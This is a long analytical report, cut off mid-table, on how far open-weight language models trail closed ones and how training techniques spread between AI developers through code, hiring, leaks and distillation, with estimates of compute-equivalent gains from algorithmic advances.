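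Rivals later closed gaps in coding within months too, at least by their own measurements. Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder with open weights in July 2025 and called it comparable to Claude Sonnet 4, which was 61 days old. In February 2026 MiniMax reported 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified for its M2.5 model, against the 80.9% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. Companies choose the test and the date when they announce a match, so these intervals are lower limits on the time needed to catch up in general. Anthropic also attributed most of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax and said that MiniMax's exchanges targeted agentic coding. If that is true, the lag for M2.5 partly reflects how quickly MiniMax could learn from Claude.

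## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, measures the capability lag by putting all models on one scale and finding how long ago closed models first reached the level of the current best open-weight model. This measure does not depend on the tests and dates that companies pick when they announce a match. The lag averaged four months over the first five months of 2026. Other measurements made that year range from about three months to ten, mostly because they use different tests.

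### Placing every model on one scale

The scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Few benchmarks include every model, so Epoch AI can't simply average the scores. It fits a statistical model to all the scores at once, which assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is roughly

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, which human-feedback training also uses to turn a difference in rewards into a probability. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. On this scale GPT-5 is at 150 and GPT-5.5 is at 158.

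Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with an index of 151.6. The first closed model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and has an index of 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days behind on the day of its release. The same calculation for the two open-weight records before it gives:

| Open-weight model | Released | Index | First closed model at or above it | Lag (days) |
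|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.22 | GPT-5 (150.00), 7 Aug 2025 | 173 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 149.94 | GPT-5 (150.00), 7 Aug 2025 | 243 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), 18 Nov 2025 | 153 |

The three lags average 190 days, but a small change in score can shift any one of them substantially. GLM-5.1 missed GPT-5's score by 0.06 points. If it had matched that score, the next closed record to beat would have been Gemini 3 Pro's, and the lag would have been 140 days. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so a 0.06-point difference is negligible.

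Epoch AI therefore allows for noise. It draws random samples from its benchmark scores, refits the index to each sample, and treats an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule can shorten the measured lag. If Kimi K2.6 passed the test against GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2, December 2025) but failed it against the models of 5 February 2026, its lag would start on 5 February and last 74 days, less than half of the 153. Epoch AI reports that the average lag would rise from four months to six if the open model had to score higher outright.

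The average covers every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Over the same period, the gap between the open-weight and closed frontiers averaged 8 index points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### From a year to four months

According to TIME, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME gave the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. In October 2025 Epoch AI published an average lag of 3.5 months for the period from January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and a gap of 7 index points (0 to 14). The 2024 estimate covered much of the same period, so a change of method must explain part of the drop.

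For each level of the index, the 2025 calculation measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The average excluded levels that no open-weight model had reached yet, which is another case of right truncation. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

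Epoch AI describes its 2026 estimate of four months as slightly longer than its earlier one. This is weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval and the two calculations average over different things. As of late November 2026, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, had no newer estimate for general capability.

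Others have published estimates since, and most of them are close to four months:

- In June 2026 yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied the same-score method to the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.
- Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months in September from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models.
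- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The measured lag can depend more on the index than on the model. In yaroslavvb's series, DeepSeek-V3 has the widest lag, having come out 9.8 months after its closest match among closed models, Claude 3 Opus. In Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, the first closed model to score above DeepSeek-V3 is o1-preview, which came out only 105 days earlier. The Artificial Analysis index uses today's hard tests, and yaroslavvb warns that early models score so low on them that their order is noisy.

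The lag varies even more when measured on single benchmarks. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), a post by a technology analyst firm, reports that an open model took 18 months to match GPT-4 on MMLU and 13 months on HumanEval. Matching GPT-4o took at most seven months. Open models matched Claude Opus 4.6's score on the science test GPQA after three months and its score on SWE-bench Verified after one. RedMonk cautions that developers mostly report these scores themselves and that test questions can leak into training data.

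The gap in percentage points has both widened and narrowed. When o1 came out, it beat the best open-weight model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA and 29 on hard competition mathematics, according to Epoch AI. A few weeks later, R1 came within about four points of o1 on GPQA. The lead also fluctuated in Mozilla's figures, as reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 that August and almost nothing in February 2025, but by 3.3 in 2026.

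### Longer lags in cybersecurity

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks that, according to Epoch AI, mostly measure how well a model can build working attacks on known weaknesses.

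One closed model may account for much of the difference. Epoch AI placed Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. Until an open-weight model matches it, the cyber lag is at least the time since April. That was four months when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August.

The British government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tested GLM-5.2 and found a lag of four to seven months. The model did about as well as the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and the seven-month-old Opus 4.5 on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models during most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed by its measurements. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly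 weaker than the best closed American models.

A developer's own numbers can suggest that there is no lag if readers see only one benchmark. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into an attack.

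### Public tests and private ones

The most serious challenge to the four-month figure is that it depends on which benchmarks are included. A 2026 analysis compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, meaning that developers can't download the questions. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open-weight model passing the same one, with thresholds usually set every 5 percentage points. Across roughly 110 measurements, open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

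The obvious explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests. They can train on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark, or fail to remove its questions from their training text. Epoch AI lists this among the limits of its estimate and expects it to make the gap look smaller than it is. Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American closed ones do. Their reputation depends on seeming to be right behind the frontier, which gives them a reason to. Lambert adds that it would be naive to attribute their success to this alone.

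Private tests also have biases, some of which exaggerate the lag. To keep questions secret, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use a third-party host that promises not to store them. These hosts sometimes run models with faulty settings or subtle software errors, which lowers their scores. Developers of closed models can also gain access to private questions. OpenAI has had access to problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's service has to send the developer the questions. Either kind of access could let closed models pass a threshold too early. The eight-to-ten-month figure may therefore be somewhat too high, while the four-month figure is probably too low.

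New kinds of test, which developers have had no time to tune for, give similar results. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones in September 2026. The test uses only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### Does the time to catch up halve with every generation?

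In the SemiAnalysis newsletter article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to measuring models from 2023 and 2026 on a single scale. They argue that each benchmark is informative only for its own time, because developers eventually master it. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose a set of tests for each, scale the scores so that the era's best result is 100, and average them. They ran most of the tests themselves, with open models set up as they would have been at release.

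| Era | Closed model to catch | Open-weight model that caught it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mar 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, Jul 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, Sep 2024 | updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (long tasks with tools) | Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Kimi K2.6, Apr 2026 | 4.8 months |

Cloutier and colleagues call the halving "remarkably consistent", but three points are weak evidence of a trend, and the third depends on the starting model. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the time fell by about 30% between the last two eras, rather than by half. The choice of tests also matters a lot in the second row, since R1 had tied with o1 on mathematics after 130 days but needed its May update to close the gap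 on this wider set of tests.

The third era's tests consist largely of coding and other computer work, where open-weight models have improved fastest. In *Prediction*, the hosting company Doubleword repeated the lag calculation on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others grew moderately, and the average stayed flat at just under five months. Lambert also wrote in Interconnects in early 2026 that the gap was holding steady at about six months. The halving therefore probably applies more to coding than to language models in general.

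### Closed models that nobody has seen

All these estimates measure from a closed model's release, and its developer has usually had it for some time by then. For GPT-4 the delay was 218 days, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, the company took another 114 days to release Fable, the first version for the general public. Safety testing accounts for part of such delays. The estimates also leave out models that companies never release, which is Epoch AI's other reason for thinking its own estimate is too low.

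Open-weight developers also hold models back. A RedMonk post of September 2026, summarized in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, found that they are taking longer to release a model's weights after announcing it. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's. RedMonk thinks the reasons for the delay have shifted from safety reviews to business. The delay lengthens the measured lag even though the developer is no further behind.

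The lag also depends on the hardware available to the user. Mozilla compared models as paid online services, but the best open-weight models are too large for most people to run themselves. Kimi K3, for example, is about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below.

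### What a lag in scores shows about techniques

If a closed developer had a secret technique that no rival could do without, its models would reach scores that open-weight models couldn't. If an open-weight model reaches those scores four months later, the technique has stopped being decisive by then, at least for the abilities the tests measure. The lag in scores therefore limits how long a decisive secret can have lasted.

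The limit is longer than four months because a technique is in use before the model that contains it comes out. Adding the 218 days before GPT-4's release to a four-month lag gives about 11 months. Four months is also an average, and the longest lags matter more to someone worried about a breakthrough. GPT-4's lead over open-weight models lasted 14 to 16 months, depending on which open model counts as the first to match it.

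Matching a score does not show that a rival adopted the technique, because it could have used more compute instead. In its October 2025 data, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Llama 3.1 405B, which outscored it, with 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta used 1.8 times as much compute, so it could have caught up with methods no better than OpenAI's. DeepSeek-V3 outscored both models with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, which points to better methods.

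Developers can also raise a score by training an existing model further. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from more post-training. Distillation can raise scores too, and Cloutier and colleagues expect it to eventually help rivals copy any advance.

Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, a little below GPT-5, which was almost six months old. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI used about 11 times as much for GPT-5, though it considers the GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot could have known every technique in GPT-5 and still trailed by months because it had fewer chips, so the lag alone does not prove that it lacked any of those techniques.

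## How techniques spread: open-source code, moving researchers and copying

A developer that trails its rivals may lack chips, knowledge or both. It can gain knowledge by using published code, hiring someone from a rival, hearing a leak or training on a rival's outputs. Each route should save some time, but it is hard to say how much because nobody knows how long the developer would have taken without it.

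### What published code was worth in 2022

In 2022, Ben Cottier made the most detailed attempt to explain how techniques spread. He studied nine efforts to build a GPT-3-like model, which he defined as a dense language model trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. Two of the nine did not meet that definition. He relied on papers, public records and correspondence with people who had worked on large models.

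Many of these projects used open-source training software. Nvidia released Megatron-LM, which splits a Transformer across many GPUs, in September 2019. Meta's OPT-175B, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and the research collaboration BigScience's BLOOM all used it. As far as Cottier could tell, all of them except OPT also used DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for the same purpose. Sid Black, a lead contributor to GPT-NeoX, told Cottier that both tools were frustrating and slow to extend but that he was glad to have them. Google and DeepMind had their own software.

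OpenAI never released the code it used to train GPT-3. Cottier estimated what that and other publication decisions had cost or saved the developers who followed:

| What OpenAI or others published or withheld | Effect | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code, if it had been public | EleutherAI finishes GPT-NeoX-20B sooner | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| The same code | Meta finishes OPT-175B sooner | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
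| Large data sets and the code to process them, not available | EleutherAI finishes later | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| GPT-3's training settings, published | EleutherAI finishes sooner | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's existence and results | DeepMind and Google scale up sooner | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |

Cottier attributes the difference between EleutherAI's and Meta's savings to Meta having more engineers and more experience. The length of the projects also matters. EleutherAI worked on its code for about 14 months, mostly with part-time volunteers, while Meta's training log covers about 11 weeks. EleutherAI's saving of two months is 14% of that time and Meta's saving of two weeks is 18%, so the savings are proportionally similar.

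The figures in the table are one researcher's judgement, and the intervals are wide. But the largest is for the news of what GPT-3 could do, not for any code or data. Once OpenAI showed that a much larger model was much more useful, other companies had a reason to spend the money on one. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, partly disagreed, and thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering rather than a surprise. OpenAI's o1 may have given the same push to DeepSeek, which already had the algorithm it used for R1.

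Cottier ranked access to compute as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3. He estimated that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries (90% interval 64% to 98%). EleutherAI, which got its GPUs free from the cloud company CoreWeave, never had enough to reproduce GPT-3 in full. Cottier ranked machine learning and engineering skill second, and the ability to discover new algorithms lower still. With the possible exception of BLOOM, only laboratories with teams of ten or more people succeeded.

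Algorithmic insight ranked as a small obstacle in 2022 largely because OpenAI had already published it. Cottier notes that nobody needed a major new idea after the GPT-3 paper. He guessed that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and the research behind it secret, someone else would have taken another six months (1 to 18) to discover a model of similar ability. The ranking therefore covers the obstacles that remain after a good paper comes out, and would be different for a technique that its inventor kept secret.

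Published code seems to matter much less to the leading labs. Cottier was 90% confident that code released a year or more after a model would speed up OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft or Anthropic by no more than a month, because they already had equivalent private code.

### Today's libraries and same-day support

A small team in 2026 starts with far more open-source code than EleutherAI had. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains working definitions of most open-weight architectures, and PEFT and vLLM cover fine-tuning and serving. Other libraries, such as Hugging Face's TRL, ByteDance's verl, OpenRLHF and prime-rl, run the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. They save a lot of engineering, because this training needs one program to generate thousands of answers quickly, another to score them and a third to compute the update, and the new parameters must then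 go back to the first program before the next step.

New open-weight models now often work in these libraries from the day they come out. Transformers and vLLM both supported OpenAI's gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, the day of its release. Developers make this possible by sharing code with the libraries' maintainers in advance. Same-day support helps rival developers less than it helps users. Rivals can read the exact architecture in working code, which saves them days or weeks of rebuilding it from a paper, but they learn little about the training data and can't use the architecture until their next pre-training run.

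The date a library adds a technique is also a poor guide to whether the library caused its adoption. DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, in February 2024. TRL added it 11 months later, in late January 2025, within two weeks of R1's release. The algorithm's central formula fits on one line, and people had just seen it work in R1, so TRL probably added it in response to demand. Many people who couldn't have written the code themselves could then use GRPO.

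### What researchers take with them

A paper leaves out most of what its writers learned, such as which settings failed and which signs warn that a training run is about to break down. The people who did the work can use this knowledge at their next employer. A researcher who trained large models told Cottier that a new team needs experts in distributed training, people who can debug the process, and enough compute to train the model several times, since the first attempt will probably fail. Hiring someone who has already trained such a model should prevent some of those failures.

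Anthropic is probably the clearest example of researchers carrying a technique to a new company, since some of its founders had worked on human-feedback training at OpenAI. But DeepMind had built a chatbot like Claude without those researchers, so we can't tell from this case how many months their experience saved.

#### Non-compete clauses

California, where most of the leading American developers are based, has voided nearly all non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century, so a researcher can leave one company and start at a competitor within days. Since January 2024 the state has also barred employers from trying to enforce non-compete clauses that workers signed in other states.

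British courts enforce non-compete clauses that protect a legitimate business interest and go no further than reasonably necessary. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had held some British staff to clauses of up to a year. In 2023 the government proposed a three-month limit, but it had not become law by the end of 2025.

A one-year noncompete clause is long compared with the time the fastest techniques take to spread. Meta used grouped-query attention two months after its publication, and Tencent and Z.ai used DeepSeek Sparse Attention within a year. Much of what a researcher knew on leaving would be public or out of date by the time the clause ended. Practical skill stays useful for longer, and so might a secret that the old employer managed to keep.

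#### Trade-secret suits

Companies that can't stop employees from leaving can still sue over trade secrets they take. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports that AI companies are turning to such suits against competitors and former employees, partly because other intellectual property law gives AI technology little protection.

The most important case so far involves Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on xAI's Grok. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he copied confidential files to a personal system three days before he resigned to join OpenAI (The San Francisco Standard, *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets*, 2025). Li has denied wrongdoing (The Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*). In February 2026 a lawyer described a parallel FBI investigation (Beck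 Reed Riden, *sarah tishler quoted in ars technica article about xai v openai lawsuit*).

xAI claimed that the files could save a competitor years of work. This is one of the few public figures for how much time a transfer of secrets might save, but it comes from a company seeking damages. It is also hard to square with xAI's own history. xAI released Grok 3 only 158 days after o1-preview, without (as far as anyone knows) having OpenAI's files.

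In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching engineers to get xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed the amended version for good, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. She reasoned that asking new hires about their past work does not amount to encouraging them to steal trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

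The ruling was about xAI's allegations, so it doesn't establish whether any of Grok's techniques reached OpenAI. It does suggest that a company can hire several engineers from a rival and talk to them about their work at little legal risk, as long as it doesn't ask for secrets. In the other prominent case, Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, and OpenAI has since accused a former employee of taking files to Apple, but both complaints concern hardware, according to Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*.

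Nobody seems to have measured how much any of this movement shortens adoption lags.

### How far ahead are insiders?

A different approach is to ask how much an employee of a leading developer knows that outsiders don't. Buck and Anders do this in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Buck Shlegeris, who drafted the post, imagines choosing between a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn over the next few months. He says he would be indifferent between the two if the crystal ball covered 2.5 months.

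The figure is Shlegeris's guess. He says it is close to the median view of the company staff he asked, but he did no survey and would like someone to do one. Two features of the question also limit what the figure can show about how techniques spread.

- **He already hears a lot.** Shlegeris talks to researchers at these companies all the time and picks up rumours, sometimes including what sound like real leaks. The gap would be larger for an ordinary outsider.
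- **He values information by its use for safety.** He ranks algorithms and architectures as the least important kind of inside knowledge, behind the companies' safety practices and the abilities of unreleased models. For somebody trying to build a competing model, the order would probably be reversed.

An employee sees only one company's secrets. Shlegeris thinks companies track rumours about their competitors well, though not perfectly. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

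His examples are more informative than the average. They include OpenAI's head starts with GPT-4 (about seven months) and o1 (about ten). Before DeepMind published Chinchilla, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew that developers should train smaller models on more text, so publication seems to have mainly helped everybody else. He suspects that there are fewer such secrets now, because competition pushes companies to release their models sooner. But he expects the trend to reverse if one company pulls far ahead, for example because its own models speed up its research, since it could then risk keeping its best models to itself.

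A rough calculation shows how much 2.5 months might matter to a developer. The RAND Corporation's report on protecting such knowledge cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A developer whose algorithms are *t* months out of date then needs

2^(t/8)

times as much compute. For 2.5 months, that is 1.24 times, or 24% more. For ten months it is 2.4 times. A rich company could make up the first gap by buying chips. The formula assumes steady progress, however, and it doesn't fit a technique like o1's, which gave the models abilities that their rivals would have struggled to buy with more pre-training.

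### Leaks and theft

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains why algorithmic insights are hard to keep secret. A model's parameters are a large file that a company can secure on a few servers, but an algorithmic insight may exist in code, slides and the heads of everyone who works with it. The most valuable insights are often short. Attention, the core of the Transformer, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

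Researchers can't pass on everything in conversation, since a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. This fits with Cottier's finding that engineering was a bigger obstacle than ideas. A rival can learn from gossip which direction to take, but still needs chips and engineers to build the system.

RAND drew on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco and follow-up interviews, with 20 experts in all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain an insight without permission, including six they added because they apply more to ideas than to model files. These include drawing secrets out of people in conversation, reading screens over their shoulders and learning from former employees. The experts considered several methods workable even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, including exploiting exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees.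 They worried most about people, especially staff who accidentally reveal things in casual conversations or conference talks.

The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which RAND converted into a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most of them thought a method would work. The score doesn't measure how often anyone uses the method, and RAND states that it did not try to estimate what a theft would be worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else discovers them or something better replaces them.

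The defences also hinder research. The report describes five levels of protection, each aimed at a more capable attacker. At the lowest two, companies mostly follow ordinary good practice. At the third, they divide research into compartments, and a researcher who needs a result from another team gets a cleaned-up summary. At the fifth, teams work in separate, shielded buildings and don't know who is in the others. A company that went that far would slow the spread of its techniques both to rivals and among its own researchers.

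Distillation gets around most of these defences because a rival needs access only to the finished model. It copies what the model can do but may reveal little about how the developer trained it. Buck and Anders point out that distillation makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than their developers' algorithms are.

### Telling the channels apart

The main difficulty in tracing how techniques spread is that several routes usually open at about the same time, and only their combined effect is visible in the finished models. When Cottier made his six-month estimate, he could not tell whether inside knowledge, the published paper or the excitement that followed had led DeepMind and Google to scale up sooner. The same problem applies to R1 and o1.

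The effect of released code should be the easiest of the three to isolate. One could take a list of papers, including those whose techniques nobody adopted, and compare how often techniques with and without code from their inventors reached a leading model within two years. It would be better to compare techniques of similar difficulty, because public code saves very little work for grouped-query attention, which takes a small change to existing code, while few teams could write FlashAttention from scratch. Researchers may also take more trouble over code for their best ideas, which would exaggerate the effect of releasing it. Another option is to look at how quickly developers adopted the same technique before and after its code came out. This would be hard to do for GRPO, because the library code and the proof that the method worked arrived in the same month.

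To test whether researchers spread techniques when they change jobs, one could check whether companies that hire a technique's inventor use it sooner than similar companies that don't. The inventor may have joined because the company was already interested in the technique, so it would help to compare California, which generally bans noncompete clauses, with Britain, where they can be enforced. A clause that keeps researchers from joining a competitor for a year delays their arrival regardless of what the new employer is working on. But the test requires knowing when companies first used each technique, which is usually secret for closed models.

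Nobody appears to have run either test. Too few cases have good dates to replace the tests, but those cases suggest that the release of code leaves much of the lag unexplained. LoRA and FlashAttention both released code, but LoRA took 21 months to reach Meta's LLaMA models and FlashAttention took about nine.

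## Engineering increments or new ideas: classifying the advances

How fast a technique spreads may depend more on what kind of technique it is than on code releases or job moves. People who expect the next breakthrough to arrive slowly often argue that the fast cases were all engineering increments, which make a known method cheaper, faster or more stable. On this view, conceptual insights took years. These open a capability that more compute spent on the older method would not have bought at a practical cost. The argument is easy to rig, because anyone who already believes it can call each slow technique an insight and each fast one an increment. Three tests leave less room for that:

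1. Does the technique leave the output mathematically unchanged? If the model computes the same answer apart from rounding, or picks its words with the same probabilities, the technique is an increment.
2. How large is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit, and does the gain grow with scale?
3. Would removing it cost money or a capability? If a developer with the older method and ten times the compute could get the ability back, removal costs only money.

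This report classifies a technique as an insight if removing it would eliminate a capability, and as an increment otherwise. The factor of ten in compute is arbitrary. Gundlach and colleagues use a figure of about 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. At that rate, a developer gets ten times the compute by waiting about 20 months.

### Where the gains in training efficiency came from

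Most of the measurements of gains come from Gundlach's team at MIT, which was trying to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho's team fitted statistical models to the results of hundreds of language models and concluded that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. According to MIT CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, the results also suggest that growth in compute accounts for most progress as long as budgets rise at least fourfold a year. But the estimate combines all techniques, so it doesn't identify the important ones.

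Gundlach's team first changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of fixed position vectors | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, an older activation function | 1.17 |
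| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. Multiplying the results of the separate tests gives a 3.55-fold loss for reverting four components at once, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than in a Model T. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding generous estimates from the literature for expert routing, better data and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

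The team then trained both kinds of network at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and fitted the results to

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for one with the older components and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's by about 2.4. The newer components hardly changed the exponent, so their gain stays about the same at any scale.

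The other gain that grows with scale comes from Chinchilla scaling, a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, their formulas give a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that model size and training text should grow about equally. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 formulas to small test models, a miscount of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

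Gundlach's team derived a formula for how many times more compute a training run needs if it follows the older advice. The factor is about 1.2 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (the team's figure for a notable 2023 model) and about 18 for 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the 2023 compute level, the team's extrapolation gives these gains since the LSTM:

| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
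| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Everything that does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms. On that basis, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%. An earlier version of the paper put their combined share at 91% for 2025 compute levels, according to *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the forum post that announced it. Ho's 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total. Gundlach's team suggests the gap may come from better data, better tokenizers, many small techniques they did not test, or errors in the exponents.

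#### Five orders of magnitude beyond the data

The 352 figure is an extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the fitted line has to hold for another five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction changes the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, even when the line still passes through the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. That range includes Ho's estimate, so the remaining factor of 6.5 may mean nothing. The claim that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust, since it held in all of these variations.

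Tuning is another weak point. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. A better training recipe for large LSTMs would shrink the gap.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho replied to the earlier version. He accepts that scale-dependence probably explains part of his own result, but he calls the extrapolation heroic and says that data matters too. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than gains that appear only with scale. His own estimate is no more certain, since Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

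### The cases sorted

The table applies the three tests to the techniques whose adoption earlier sections traced. Gains are for runs of about 10²² FLOP where a measurement or extrapolation exists. Lags run from publication to first use by a leading developer. If the inventor was the first user, a second figure gives the lag to the first known outside user.

| Technique | Same output? | Compute-equivalent gain | Removal costs | Lag in months | Class |
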